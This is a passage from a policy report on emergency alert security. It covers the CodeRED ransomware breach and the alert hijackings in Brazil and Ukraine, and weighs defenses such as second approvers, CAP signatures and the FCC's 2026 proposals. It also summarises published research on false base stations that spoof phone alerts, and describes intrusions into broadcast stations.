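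Crisis24, the company that runs CodeRED, retired the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one. It rebuilt the data from a backup dated March 31, so people who signed up in the seven months after that could be missing from the restored lists. The intruders also took names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. A criminal group called INC Ransom claimed the attack and said it got in on November 1 and encrypted the files on November 10. The sheriff's office in Douglas County, Colorado, canceled its CodeRED contract.

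IPAWS kept working, so a county with another console connected to it could still send phone alerts. But CodeRED also offered a connection to IPAWS, and a county that used no other console would have lost its access to IPAWS too. Phone alerts can't fully replace a service like CodeRED, which could also call the landlines of people who have no mobile phone.

### What would have helped

The table gives a judgment on each defense for three of the cases. It omits Russia because almost nothing is public about how the hackers got in, apart from their own claims.

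| Defense | Air Alert | Brazil | CodeRED | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong login | Can't tell | Yes, if outsiders did it | Can't tell | Staff locked out in a disaster |
| Dedicated workstation | Yes, if Hitcore's story is true | Can't tell | Can't tell | Harder to send from home |
| Limits on area and message type | Probably some help | Yes, if the limits had worked | No | Harder to cover for a neighbor |
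| Second approver | Probably | Only if the approver's account was safe | No | Delay to real alerts |
| Anomaly alarm | Faster response | Faster response | Perhaps | False alarms |
| Cut-off | Yes, it ended the attack | Yes, but only a full shutdown worked | No | Stops real alerts too |
| Backup sender | Yes, other channels kept working | Can't tell | Yes | One more system to protect |

**Logins and workstations.** After the hijacking, Brazil's government made users confirm each login with a code sent to their phone. Gabriel writes that this second check would have been enough to stop the hackers. That is right if outsiders had stolen the passwords, but not if the account holders sent the alerts themselves, because they would have received the codes.

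A storm that knocks out mobile masts can stop the code for the second login check from arriving, so the official who needs to send a flood warning can't log in. A physical security key that plugs into the console doesn't need a phone signal. Staff sometimes lose keys, so the agency should keep a spare in a safe.

A strong login may not have helped in Ukraine. If intruders control the workstation, they may be able to act after the operator has logged in properly. A better defense in that case is a computer that staff use only for alerts, with no email, private messages or downloads. If Hitcore's story is true, this measure would have helped most, because a malicious file opened on another computer would have been much less likely to reach the control panel. It is also kinder to staff than expecting them never to be tricked by a stranger who befriends them.

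Many small agencies have one person on call, who sends alerts at night from a laptop at home. A second laptop used only for sending alerts would remove most of the security risk, if the agency pays for it and someone keeps it updated.

Brazil's emergency fix shows that tightening access can keep local teams from sending alerts. The government first blocked all access from outside the ministry's own network, so only the national office could use the platform. Local teams, which send a large share of Brazil's alerts, had to wait for a private network connection that officials expected to have ready on June 25, five days after the shutdown. A shutdown that long could have been very dangerous in the rainy season. São Paulo adopted phone alerts after rains in February 2023 killed 65 people around São Sebastião.

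Limiting the area that each authority can alert is inexpensive, and such a limit would have kept Brazil's false alerts within one state if it had worked as officials described. Someone needs to test the limit by trying to send a harmless practice message outside the permitted area and checking that the system refuses it. The central gateway should enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls a console may be able to bypass a rule enforced only there. IPAWS works this way, and FEMA approves each American authority for particular areas and types of event.

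Restricting each county to alerting its own area causes a problem when a flood disables one county's emergency center and the neighboring county has to send warnings for it. The two counties can get permission beforehand to send alerts for each other, but then someone who hijacks either county's console can send alerts to both.

Alarms for unusual activity are harder to get right because real disasters are unusual too. Software that blocked every rare alert would block the ones that matter most. A high volume of alerts isn't a reliable warning sign either. Air Alert's 122 notifications in under ten minutes look absurd in hindsight, but an operator may have to warn many regions at once during a large missile attack.

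Combinations of unusual signs are better evidence of misuse than a single one. The system should phone a colleague if alerts for chemical weapons, radiation and street fighting all go out within minutes when the Air Force has passed on no such warning. It should do the same if an account from Pará sends a tornado warning to Belo Horizonte. Calling a person is safer than blocking the message. Some false alerts will still get out, but somebody will know within a minute or two and can stop the rest.

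The dates INC Ransom gave for the CodeRED attack imply that the intruders had access for nine days before they encrypted anything. An alarm on the provider's servers might have caught them in that time, but the criminals are the only source for those dates.

**A second approver.** Hawaii's false missile warning is the best-known argument for requiring a second person to approve an alert. The officer who sent it thought the attack was real, so when the software asked whether he was sure, he clicked yes. Asking the same person twice does little to catch a sincere mistake. The state later began requiring two people to send a missile alert or a test of one.

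A second approver is also the only defense in the table that would have stopped a dishonest account holder. But in Brazil somebody used two authorized accounts. If any two accounts had been enough to send a message, one intruder with both passwords could have approved his own. The approver needs a separate computer and a login that requires more than a password, and should preferably work in a different office.

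The main objection to the approval rule is the delay, which can be measured with the same reasoning used to decide when to warn. As an invented example, suppose a city sends four urgent alerts a year, each of which would prevent $2 million of loss if it went out at once. If each minute of delay loses 5% of that, and it takes three minutes to reach the approver at night, the delay costs 15% of $2 million, or $300,000, per alert. That is $1.2 million a year. If the rule prevents one false alert every ten years, that false alert would have to cost at least $12 million for the rule to be worth having. A mistaken gas warning in one city will rarely cost that much.

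The answer changes for a national system, where a loss of only $2 for each of Air Alert's 6.6 million users would come to about $13 million. It also changes for kinds of alert that an agency almost never sends, because the delay would rarely occur. So it makes sense to let one person send an ordinary local warning and to require two for an alert to a whole state, or for a nuclear, chemical or missile alert. Nearly all of Ukraine's false messages were of the kinds that would need two people. A three-minute delay matters most for a missile warning, so its approvers have to be in the building, at the console.

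Every agency needs a way to stop all sending at once without using the compromised console. In Brazil, staff disabled one login, but the messages kept coming. The Ukrainian engineers ended the attack by switching off the servers as well as the panel. In the United States, the natural place for this shutoff is IPAWS, because every phone alert from a local console passes through it.

The switch stops true warnings along with the false ones. When the developers suspended Air Alert, Ukrainian authorities had been warning of another large Russian strike within days, possibly on Kyiv's energy supply. The gap probably mattered more for drones and cruise missiles, which may leave people time to act on a notification, than for ballistic missiles, which Ihnat said arrive so fast that the app has trouble warning of them. A full shutdown also prevents an agency from sending a correction to the phones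 that got the false alert. The switch needs protection as strict as the console's, because an intruder who gained access to it could silence a whole country's alerts without ransomware.

The cut-off is much safer to use if there is a second way to warn people. In Ukraine, sirens and Kyiv's separate city app, Kyiv Digital, kept working. For a county that depends on CodeRED, a backup could be a second console from a different company with its own connection to IPAWS, or a neighboring jurisdiction with permission to send alerts on its behalf. The county should also keep its own recent copy of the contact list, so it doesn't have to rely on a provider's seven-month-old backup.

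A second console gives attackers another target, and staff who rarely use it may forget how. An agency could send every other monthly practice message from the backup.

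## Signing alerts and rejecting unsigned ones

A forger who can't get into an alert console can still try to send fake messages that look like they came from one. Digital signatures stop these fakes only if stations reject unsigned messages, which American rules don't yet require.

### How stations check a CAP alert

A chemical warning from Toledo would have to pass two signature checks before a radio station aired it. IPAWS checks the city's signature and rejects the alert if the signature is invalid. The station's EAS equipment then checks the signature that IPAWS adds.

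Sage Alerting Systems (2026), which makes EAS equipment, has asked the FCC to define "valid" in its rules. Sage proposes three conditions:

1. The signature follows the CAP standard.
2. A chain of certificates connects the signer to an organization that the equipment already trusts, and none of the certificates has expired.
3. The fingerprint that the equipment computes from the alert matches the one in the signature.

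Because of the chain, a station doesn't need to know every sender in advance. Its equipment stores a few top-level certificates, and the holder of each one vouches for the certificates below it. One expired certificate breaks the chain. A wrong clock can also break it, because equipment whose clock is a year ahead will treat a good certificate as expired. Digital Alert Systems (2026), another manufacturer, lists clock errors among the known causes of failure.

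Sage wants stations to download the certificates beforehand. They could then check a signed alert that came by satellite while the internet was down.

The signature check should also cover audio, since a CAP alert can link to a recording for stations to play. *Security Aspects of Emergency Alerting System (EAS)* (2018), a report by CSRIC, the FCC's advisory council on communications security, recommended putting a fingerprint of the recording in the signed alert.

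### The gap for unsigned alerts

Since 2018, FCC rules have required stations to reject a CAP alert with an invalid signature. A station may still air a CAP alert with no signature, so a forger can avoid the signature check by not signing the alert.

The FCC left this gap on purpose. Many state and local authorities weren't using IPAWS or signatures in 2018, and a strict rule would have blocked their alerts. The FCC also thought it was too early to decide while its advisory council, CSRIC, was studying the question. In December 2018, CSRIC recommended that stations air no CAP alert without a valid signature. The FCC proposed such a rule seven and a half years later.

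None of the hijackings the FCC describes came in as an unsigned CAP alert. The intruders behind the 2013 zombie hoax and the recent radio attacks got into poorly protected equipment at the stations, so a signature rule would not have stopped them. The FCC bases its case for the rule on possible future attacks, arguing that better passwords and firewalls at stations won't prevent hostile states from originating their own false alerts.

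Digital Alert Systems adds that unsigned messages can also cause accidents, for example when a test message enters the live system by mistake. CSRIC studied test mix-ups and concluded that no change to the alert format would prevent them. That seems right, at least when the test message also has a valid signature.

### The FCC's 2026 proposal

On June 25, 2026, the FCC proposed that stations reject every CAP alert without a valid signature. *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, distinguishes this proposal from the rules the FCC adopted in the same document, which require stations to protect their equipment with strong passwords, prompt updates and firewalls. The public had until August 31 to comment on the proposal and until September 29 to reply, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Comment and Reply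 Comment Dates* (2026). The FCC had not adopted the signature requirement when the reply period closed.

Since FEMA, not the FCC, controls IPAWS, the proposal tells stations what to reject and doesn't tell counties what to sign.

Both manufacturers support signing alerts and rejecting unsigned ones. Digital Alert Systems says its current equipment can already reject unsigned alerts, so its customers would only have to check that the option is on. NAB also supports the idea in *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2026), but wants the FCC to phase it in and avoid forcing stations to buy new equipment. NAB also asks that the equipment notify someone at the station and keep a record when a signature fails. That's a sensible request, because a rejected alert may be genuine, and station staff won't know to check with the county if the equipment discards it silently.

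The agreement between these groups is less independent than it looks, because Harold Price of Sage, Kelly Williams of NAB, and Edward Czarnecki, now a vice president at Digital Alert Systems, all sat on the working group behind the 2018 recommendation. But their organizations would have to build or run the system, so they have good reason to object if it can't work. Washington State's emergency agency, which wasn't on the group, has separately asked for authentication all the way from the authority to the public.

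The main worry is the CAP networks that some states run outside IPAWS. Authorities that use IPAWS already have to sign their alerts, so the rule would change little for them. But if a state network can't produce signatures, stations would have to ignore every CAP alert it sends. Nobody seems to know how many such networks exist. Members of CSRIC's group knew of several in 2018 but had no count, and the FCC was still asking in 2026.

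A county on one of these networks could join IPAWS, but *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2025) points out that the staff and software are expensive for small and rural agencies, and that some struggle to keep paying for them once a federal grant runs out.

Sage suggests a cheaper way, in which an authority would sign an alert with the certificate it already has for IPAWS and send it through IPAWS and a state network at once. Stations could verify the alert whichever way it arrived, and they wouldn't have to track a separate set of certificates for each state. But every route would then depend on one federal issuer. CSRIC thought the FCC should weigh this approach against the value of local control.

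Digital Alert Systems wants an inventory of the outside networks, and time for them to test, before the rule takes effect. That's the right order because an inventory would cost little, and cutting off a county's route to its radio stations during a flood could do more harm than the gap has done so far.

### How often the checks fail

Any check that can reject a forged alert can also reject a real one. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the nationwide test of October 4, 2023, when 23 of 20,682 participants (0.11%) reported signature problems in receiving the alert. Another 17 reports described signature problems in passing it on, according to Digital Alert Systems. At the same rate, fewer than 30 of the roughly 25,800 broadcasters, cable systems and satellite providers counted by the FCC would have a problem receiving the alert.

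Sage keeps its own log of every alert on the IPAWS feed. It says signatures caused problems early on, especially when software altered unusual characters in transit and so changed the alert's fingerprint, but that there have been no such problems since 2021.

These results are good, but the test was an easy case. FEMA had scheduled it, and participants reported their own problems. The alert also came from IPAWS, which has signed alerts for years, so the test didn't show how a state network that has never signed one would perform.

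The 0.11% average also doesn't measure the chance of a widespread simultaneous failure. If IPAWS's certificate expired unnoticed, nearly every station would reject its alerts at once. The proposal wouldn't add to that risk, because stations already have to reject invalid signatures, but it would stop a state network from sending unsigned alerts when its signing system breaks. Digital Alert Systems therefore wants authorities and manufacturers to agree on emergency procedures beforehand.

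### Why the older relay is harder to sign

Over the internet, a few hundred extra bytes make no noticeable difference. Legacy EAS sends its data as sound, at roughly 65 bytes a second. CSRIC estimated how long a signature would take at that speed. A 2,048-bit signature is 256 bytes long, and CSRIC allowed another 24 bytes for identifying the key and other overhead:

(256 + 24) / 65 ≈ 4.3 seconds

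Radio reception is noisy, so a station would send the signature twice, which takes 8.6 seconds. If three stations in the relay each add the full delay, the last station's audience hears the warning about 26 seconds late.

The FCC worries that each station would have to create its own signature before passing an alert on. CSRIC and Sage both describe a simpler design in which only the originator signs the alert and the other stations repeat the signature unchanged, so far fewer stations would need a signing key. This design wouldn't save much time, though, because each station would still have to send the extra tones.

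The manufacturers have estimates of their own. The last column assumes that each station adds the full delay.

| Estimate | Added by one station | Added by a chain of three |
|---|---|---|
| CSRIC, 2,048-bit signature sent twice | 8.6 seconds | About 26 seconds |
| Sage Alerting Systems, shorter signature sent more than once | 10 to 20 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
| Digital Alert Systems, 64-byte signature sent three times | 4 to 4.5 seconds | 12 to 14 seconds |

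Digital Alert Systems calculated its figure for a proposed format. Sage calls its own range a starting point but has tested a similar system, so planning for the longer delay would be prudent. Signatures may also need to be longer. Sage expects the tones to be too slow eventually, and the FCC has asked whether the design should allow for quantum computers, which could break today's signatures. A signature ten times as long as the 64-byte one would take about ten seconds to send once.

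A delay of half a minute is tolerable for most warnings. The earlier example used an invented figure, that each minute of delay reduces the harm an alert prevents by 5%. At that rate, a 26-second delay reduces it by about 2%. The FCC has asked whether the signature could replace part of the attention signal, the 8 to 25 seconds of noise that comes before the message. If it could, much of the delay would disappear.

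Noise is a bigger problem. If a required signature arrives garbled, the station has to reject the alert even if the rest came through perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that noise ruins one in ten copies of the signature. A station that gets two copies would lose both 1% of the time, so about 3% of genuine alerts relayed through three stations in a row would be rejected along the way. A third copy would cut the three-station figure to 0.3%. Real noise often comes in bursts that ruin all the copies together, so the true losses could be higher.

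Certificates are another difficulty because they typically last a year and stations get new ones over the internet. A station can check signatures offline using stored certificates, but if a sender switches to a new certificate while the station is cut off, the station can't check that sender's new signatures. Long outages do happen. NAB said in its 2026 comments that cell sites were down for four days in the 2023 Maui wildfires, almost two weeks in parts of North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024, and up to three weeks in some Louisiana parishes after Hurricane Ida in 2021.

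If senders renewed their certificates at random times of the year, about 6% of them would do so during any three-week outage, and a station without internet would start rejecting their genuine alerts. If each sender published its new certificate a month before using it, a station that downloaded certificates promptly would keep accepting genuine alerts throughout a three-week outage.

The hardest obstacle is the National Weather Service, which issues most of the alerts that broadcasters receive. It sends them unsigned and in the older format over its own network, NOAA Weather Radio. Because of technical problems, the Weather Service asked for its alerts to be blocked on IPAWS, so they don't reach broadcasters that way. NAB has urged the agencies to settle the matter.

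As long as this continues, stations have to accept unsigned tones. Sage concludes that signing only the other legacy alerts would cost money and bring little protection. The CAP proposal is also limited, since it covers only the small share of broadcast alerts that arrive as CAP messages. Signing weather alerts could disrupt the millions of household weather radios that respond to the same tones, so engineers would first have to test a wide range of receivers.

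### Signing the relay, retiring it or leaving it alone

Retiring the relay would be the simplest option for security, because every remaining alert could carry a signature. NCTA, the cable industry's association, wants this. Sage opposes it but concedes that a relay that needed constant internet access might as well be replaced by a system that uses only CAP.

The objection is that radio keeps working when other systems fail. After Hurricane Helene, Mark Starling of the North Carolina station WWNC said, "The only thing that was left standing was AM and FM radio." The National Association of Broadcasters, which quotes him, represents stations that benefit when people think radio is indispensable, but the outage figures it cites come from the FCC and the Congressional Research Service. APCO, the emergency communications association, says the relay's hardened transmitters reach over 90% of the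 population. The FCC's June decision to keep the relay looks right.

Signing relayed alerts would let a station verify them no matter how many other stations had handled them. However, CSRIC warned that giving many stations signing credentials might create a new risk, because each credential could be stolen.

When a station converts a signed CAP alert into tones, the original signature no longer matches because the message has changed. Sage and Digital Alert Systems disagree about how to fix this. Sage would include a second signature in the CAP alert, made in advance for the tone version. Digital Alert Systems would have the station sign its own conversion with a key that can't be used to originate alerts. Sage's approach seems safer because the known intruders got in through stations, but it would require changing the software on a great many alert consoles.

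The argument for leaving the relay unsigned is that forgery on it has been rare or nonexistent. As of 2018, CSRIC had found no compromised relay transmissions. It did find cases in which broadcasters had aired real alert tones by mistake or for effect. In one, a syndicated radio show played a recording of an old alert, and the broadcaster, iHeart, paid $1 million. Since March 2019, the FCC has required equipment to check whether an alert is still in its valid period, which is simpler than checking a signature and can stop stations from passing on many stale alerts.

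That record is reassuring, but it predates AI that makes it easy to produce a convincing official voice. Signing a legacy alert wouldn't help much against a faked voice because, as Sage points out, the signature would protect the coded data, such as the type of event and the area, but not the spoken message.

As a compromise, equipment that hears an alert over the relay can look for a signed CAP version when the internet is working and air that one. FCC rules already require stations to use the CAP version when one is available. During an outage, the station would accept the tones unsigned. This would preserve the relay as a backup and add no delay to the tones, though the station would spend a moment searching, but it would give the least protection during an outage. The Weather Service would also have to send its alerts through IPAWS, and stations would need a rule for tones with no CAP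 match, since some local alerts begin as tones.

Getting weather alerts into IPAWS looks better than signing the relay now. It would bring most broadcast warnings under the CAP signature rule at once, and nobody would have to replace a weather radio. If forged relay alerts start to appear, the case for signing the tones will be much stronger.

### Where the key is kept

A signature protects an alert only between signing and checking. The 2026 attacks on Brazil's and Ukraine's systems show why it matters where the key is kept.

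Brazil's national platform relies on the login to decide who may send an alert. If the platform had also signed everything it passed to the phone companies, all ten false alerts would have had valid signatures, because they came from the platform. The tighter access controls the government introduced afterwards protect the link between local officials and the platform, where the attack happened.

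In Ukraine, the intruders were inside the systems of the team that runs the Air Alert app, but not the Air Force's. If the Air Force had signed each missile warning with its own key, and the app on people's phones had checked the signature, the false message about an Oreshnik strike would have failed the check unless the intruders had also broken into the Air Force's systems. The false radiation and chemical warnings would still have gone out unless the agencies responsible for those hazards had signed their warnings too. The Air Force would also have had to sign within seconds when ballistic missiles were on the way.

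IPAWS falls between the two, because the county and the gateway each sign with their own key. An intruder at a station has neither key, but an intruder at a county console can send alerts that carry valid signatures from both.

An alert sent by mistake can also carry a valid signature. CSRIC describes a case in Alaska in which software misread a test tsunami warning as real and sent it out over EAS. CSRIC judged that changing the EAS format wouldn't prevent such errors. Changing the format also wouldn't help with advertisements that imitate the alert sound, which can alarm an audience even when no equipment treats them as alerts.

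The public never sees the signature, so a television viewer who sees the alert's text and hears its tones can't tell whether the station checked it. Signing the broadcast from cell tower to phone is a separate problem. Signature rules for stations can't stop a fake television alert that spreads as a video clip on social media, because the clip doesn't pass through a station's EAS equipment.

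## Protecting the link between mast and phone

Radio and television stations can check the signature on a CAP alert, but the alerts that reach phones are unsigned. A phone displays any alert that arrives in the right format from the mast it is listening to, so someone with a false base station can send a fake warning to nearby phones without access to an alert console, IPAWS or a signing key.

### Why phones show alerts without proof of the sender

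In an ordinary connection, the phone and its network prove their identities to each other with a secret key in the SIM card. But the phone first has to listen to broadcasts from nearby masts to find out which networks are there and how to connect. Alerts travel in the same open broadcasts, so a phone can receive and display one before it has any evidence of who runs the mast.

3GPP, the standards body behind this design, writes the technical rules for mobile networks worldwide and wants a warning to reach every phone in the area. In Toledo, that would include the phone of a tourist whose operator has no agreement with any American network, a phone with no SIM card, and the phone of a resident whose operator's masts have lost power. None of these phones can complete the usual identity check with the network sending the warning, so their owners would miss the warning if phones required the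 check.

ETSI's *Public Warning System (PWS) requirements* (2026), the European edition of the 3GPP standard, states that unless a country's regulators ask for protection, "there shall be no protection against false Warning Notifications", and phones must accept every alert. The standard does require networks to broadcast only alerts from an authorized source. American phone companies get theirs from IPAWS, so alerts are checked on the way to the mast but not between the mast and the phone.

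Phones don't acknowledge alerts either, so an operator can't tell which phones received a real warning and gets no signal when phones receive a false one.

### What happened in the laboratory

Lee, Lee and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder gave the first public demonstration in 2019, in *This is Your President Speaking*. They set up a small 4G network and sent fake Presidential Alerts (now called National Alerts) to phones in a box that blocks radio signals. All nine phones, from five manufacturers, displayed the alerts.

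The team then measured how often a fake alert got through as the false signal grew stronger relative to a legitimate one, using two phone models and 20 attempts at each level. Once the false signal was clearly stronger, at least 90% of attempts on idle phones succeeded. Phones in use were harder to reach because they first had to lose their existing connection.

For the stadium estimate, the researchers measured the signal from a real AT&T mast around the university's football stadium, then simulated four small false base stations outside its corners. In the simulation, 49,300 of the 50,000 seats received a signal strong enough for a 90% success rate. If each of those seats held one phone, about 44,000 phones would show the alert. That figure is probably too high because it assumes all the phones are idle, which is unlikely at a football game.

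An estimate for a campus building relied more on measurement. Researchers transmitted a harmless signal with no alert in it, mapped the strength of that signal and the real mast's throughout the building, and applied the laboratory success rates. A single weak transmitter would have reached idle phones with 90% success over about 26% of the floor area, and phones in use over about 18%. Attacks like these are local, whereas the Brazilian hijacking reached several states because it used the official platform.

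*You have been warned* (Bitsikas and Pöpper, 2022) found that 5G had not fixed the problem. The researchers tested five phones from different manufacturers on their own network, in a confined laboratory with everything within 10 meters. All five displayed false alerts. A phone stayed with the false base station for around 40 seconds, or at least 55 seconds when the attacker also relayed the phone's ordinary traffic. The 55-second figure is less certain because the test equipment could only approximate the relay.

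They also stopped true alerts from reaching all five phones. In some tests the phone didn't recover until someone restarted it or switched airplane mode on and off, and emergency calls over 5G failed as well. Suppressing alerts may be more dangerous than sending false ones, because people notice a false alert and officials can deny it within minutes, while a missing alert draws no attention. Since phones don't acknowledge alerts, the operator's records would show a normal broadcast.

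Newer phones behave the same way. In *From Spoofing to Trust*, Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026) tested four phones and a tablet, most of them running Android 16 or iOS 26, in a controlled environment. All five showed false alerts, even from a base station that didn't claim to belong to the phone's own operator, as long as none of that operator's masts were available, which is the situation the open design is meant for.

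One of their fakes closely copied a real Saudi test alert in Arabic and English, with a working link added. This complicates Sutton's case for putting links in real alerts, because people used to tapping them will tap a forger's too. Agencies can reduce the risk by always using the same official web address and publicizing it beforehand.

| Study | Measured | Modelled or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 4G | False alerts on nine phones, success rate by signal strength on two models | Reach in a stadium and a campus building |
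| Bitsikas and Pöpper, 5G | False alerts shown and true alerts suppressed on five phones | Effect on a crowd |
| Abou Hasna and colleagues, 5G | False alerts on five devices | Not estimated |

None of the three teams sent a false alert to the public, so nobody has measured how many phones on a real street would receive one.

### Signing the broadcast

If authorities signed each phone alert, phones could check it much as stations check a CAP message. 3GPP's *Study on Security aspects of Public Warning System (PWS)* (2022) describes seven candidate designs but recommends none.

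A signature would fit in most alerts. Lee and colleagues added a signature and time stamp totaling 68 bytes to a test alert, and their software phone then accepted only signed messages. Alerts travel in 82-byte pages, each of which holds 93 characters of plain English text. A full 360-character alert fills four pages, so the signature would add a fifth. The older 90-character version would grow from one page to two, though the FCC has proposed retiring it. Japan's earthquake warnings are the exception, because the first notice has to reach phones within four seconds and contains only a few bytes, which leaves little room for a signature.

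Getting the right public key onto every phone is harder. Manufacturers could install it, or the operator could send it after the phone and network have checked each other's identities, which is the method Lee and colleagues prefer. That method works less well on old 2G networks, where the network doesn't prove its identity to the phone, so a false base station could hand out a false key. One fix in the 3GPP study makes the phone wait before it trusts a new key. A forger in a crowd would probably have left by then. But the phone of a traveler who had just landed in another country would reject true warnings until the wait was over, and a false alarm could easily cause panic in an airport.

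Roaming also gives attackers a way around the signature. Suppose one country signs its alerts and its neighbor doesn't. Phones from the first country would have to accept unsigned alerts across the border, or their owners would miss genuine warnings there. A false base station in the first country could then send fake alerts by posing as the neighbor's network. According to 3GPP, every design in its study carries some risk that people will miss warnings while abroad, and work on a standard will be "in vain" if regulators won't accept that risk.

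Old phones and slow networks would make the transition awkward for years. Bitsikas and Pöpper worked out what happens in each combination:

| Network signs its alerts? | Phone rejects unsigned alerts? | Can false alerts get through? | Does the phone reject true alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (today) | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Signing alerts brings no protection until phones reject unsigned ones, and they can't safely do that until every network signs. Broadcasters face the same problem with unsigned CAP alerts, but they have far fewer devices to update.

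Lee and colleagues suggest starting with the National Alert. Only one office would need a private key, and phone owners can't turn this kind of alert off. It's a sensible place to test the idea, but it would protect only National Alerts. A forger could still send a fake chemical warning as an ordinary alert, and most people would see it.

Signing alerts also doesn't prevent suppression, which remains possible in all four rows of the table. To prevent it, networks would have to sign the basic broadcasts that phones use to find a mast, so that phones ignored false base stations. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) proposes a signature scheme for this first contact and tests it on open-source 5G software. Bitsikas and Pöpper think signing all the basic broadcasts is the more viable approach, but add that nobody has measured the burden on real 5G networks, including the extra load, the renewal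 and cancellation of certificates, and support for old phones. They warn that signing only some of the broadcasts would leave a way to suppress alerts.

### Detecting false base stations

Operators can also look for false base stations without changing the alerts. Phones routinely report the signals they detect so that the network can manage connections. Ericsson's *Detecting false base stations in mobile networks* describes a 3GPP framework from 2018 that searches these reports for signs of false base stations. This needs no new keys and would work with existing phones.

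Detection comes too late to stop a false alert, which is already on the screen when the operator starts to investigate. A phone stuck on a false base station also can't report anything to its real network until it reconnects. Detection is more useful for finding the transmitter and for telling officials quickly that an alert was fake.

Bitsikas and Pöpper suggest having phones send back a fingerprint of each alert they receive. The network could compare the fingerprints with the alerts it sent, and not every phone would need to take part. They also propose a public web page where people could look up genuine alerts. The page would be cheap and would help against fakes of every kind, but only for people who have an internet connection and stop to check.

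### Checks on the phone

A phone could do some checking itself. The strictest rule would be to ignore all alerts until the phone has completed the identity check with its network. Lee and colleagues say this would greatly reduce the risk, but it would cut off people without a valid subscription and anyone whose phone was between masts, and so lose most of what the open design was meant to achieve.

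Abou Hasna and colleagues propose checking an alert against neighboring masts. A real warning usually comes from several masts, often run by different companies, while a fake probably comes from one. The phone would store the alert, listen briefly to those masts, and mark it as verified if enough of them were broadcasting the same message. This needs no keys, subscription or changes to the network.

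The check worked as intended in a laboratory test on a software phone, not a commercial handset. When there were no neighboring masts to compare, it marked the alert unverified. True alerts would get the same label in remote valleys with a single mast, and in towns where a hurricane had knocked out the other masts. A forger with several transmitters might pass the check.

Even in a city, a phone that checks an alert against another company's mast could mark a true alert as unverified. Companies repeat alerts on different schedules, so the phone might check when the other mast isn't broadcasting. In letters to the FCC about a 2021 test, AT&T said it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, T-Mobile said every five minutes on its main networks, and Verizon said once, a minute after the first broadcast. The FCC has proposed making companies send alerts consistently to people who enter the area until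 the emergency ends, which should make these checks more reliable.

Whether a phone should block a suspicious alert or only label it matters more than which check it uses. As an invented example, suppose a city with a million phones sends five genuine alerts a year, and a strict check wrongly blocks each one on 1% of phones. People would miss 50,000 warnings a year. If a stadium attack reached 44,000 phones, the city would need more than one such attack a year for the check to block more false alerts than true ones. If the check failed only 0.11% of the time, the rate at which stations reported signature problems in the 2023 nationwide test, the break-even point would be one attack about every eight years. Missing a true warning will usually do more harm than seeing a false one, so attacks would have to be more frequent than this to justify blocking.

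Labeling an unverified alert is safer than blocking it because the warning still appears. But some people in the path of a real flood will read "unverified" and wait. Lee and colleagues point designers to research on browser security warnings, where similar problems have come up. For a chemical leak, the label could tell people to close the windows first and then check an official page.

### Whether regulators should require protection

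In 2022 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to take steps to ensure that phones display only valid alerts. In June 2026 it dropped the proposal and left WEA out of the new security rules it imposed on broadcasters. A 2016 CSRIC report had listed false base stations among the risks to WEA, but the FCC said there had been no reports of a successful attack using one. It concluded that best practices were enough for now.

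The mobile industry supported this. AT&T and the trade association CTIA argued that international standards bodies were better placed to deal with false base stations, and the standards group ATIS questioned whether such an attack on WEA had a realistic chance of success. Nobody who commented on the 2022 proposal backed a rule on false base stations.

Emergency agencies in Washington State, New York State and Sonoma County, California, however, want stronger security for phone alerts, and Washington explicitly asks for protection all the way from the originator to the public. The FCC replied that none of them had adequately explained how the benefits would outweigh the costs. Researchers raised the issue earlier. The Colorado team reported its findings to the FCC, FEMA, 3GPP, the big phone companies and the main phone manufacturers in January 2019, before publishing them.

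The lack of reported attacks is good evidence that nobody has sent a fake alert to a large crowd, since a false missile warning on thousands of phones in a stadium would quickly make the news. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has suppressed real alerts, which victims might never notice, or sent a fake to a few dozen phones. ATIS's doubt also looks hard to maintain after three laboratory studies in which every device displayed the fake alerts, although none of the studies tested a crowd outdoors.

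Criminals already use false base stations to send scam texts. In June 2025 a London court jailed a man who had driven around the city with a transmitter in his car, sending fraudulent messages to nearby phones. Cases like this show that people outside laboratories can get the equipment and that ordinary phones connect to it, but not that anyone has used it to send emergency alerts, which travel by a different route from texts. Scammers want to go unnoticed, and an alarm on every phone in the street would bring the police, but that would not deter someone who wanted to cause panic.

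The FCC's reliance on 3GPP is the weakest part of its case. Ericsson (2022), a network equipment maker, reports that a round of 3GPP work on false base stations ended without agreement on any of the proposed solutions. 3GPP's *Study on 5G security enhancements against False Base Stations (FBS)* (2023) later presented several candidate solutions. The FCC encouraged 3GPP to turn these into best practices that companies can adopt, but acknowledges that 3GPP has published no update to the study since.

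But in its separate study of alert security, the standards body 3GPP said it chose nothing because regulators had provided no input. Its standard protects phones against false alerts only where a regulator requires it, and the American regulator is waiting for 3GPP.

The FCC's decision not to impose a rule in 2026 was still reasonable, because phone companies had no agreed standard to follow and a hasty rule could have blocked real warnings. The FCC could help produce a standard without imposing a rule, by telling 3GPP how many missed warnings it would tolerate, whether phones should label or block alerts they can't verify, and how Americans' phones should treat alerts abroad.

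## Securing radio, television and cable stations

Intruders have aired fake alerts on American radio, television and cable since at least 2013, whereas nobody has reported a false base station sending one to the American public. The intruders got in through equipment that the stations or cable companies ran themselves, and in several cases the station seems never to have changed the default password.

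### Two ways into a station

When an alert arrives for a station's area, a device called the EAS unit interrupts the program, sends out the tones and plays the message. It often does this automatically, so a tornado warning at 3 a.m. doesn't depend on someone being awake. An intruder who controls the unit can make it broadcast an alert that no authority sent.

The second weak point is the studio-to-transmitter link, which carries the program to a transmitter that may be miles away. Some stations send the audio over the internet. The receiver broadcasts whatever audio it gets, so an intruder who takes over the link can replace the whole program. People in the studio may not notice, because everything still sounds normal there.

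At either point, the intruder is already past the signature check.

### The zombie hoax, February 2013

In February 2013, the television station WNMU in Marquette, Michigan, was showing a children's program when a voice warned of zombies. *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (Karoub and Brown, 2013) reports similar messages in California, Montana and New Mexico, including one that said the dead were "rising from their graves and attacking the living". A legal bulletin, *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), counts ten affected television stations in five states.

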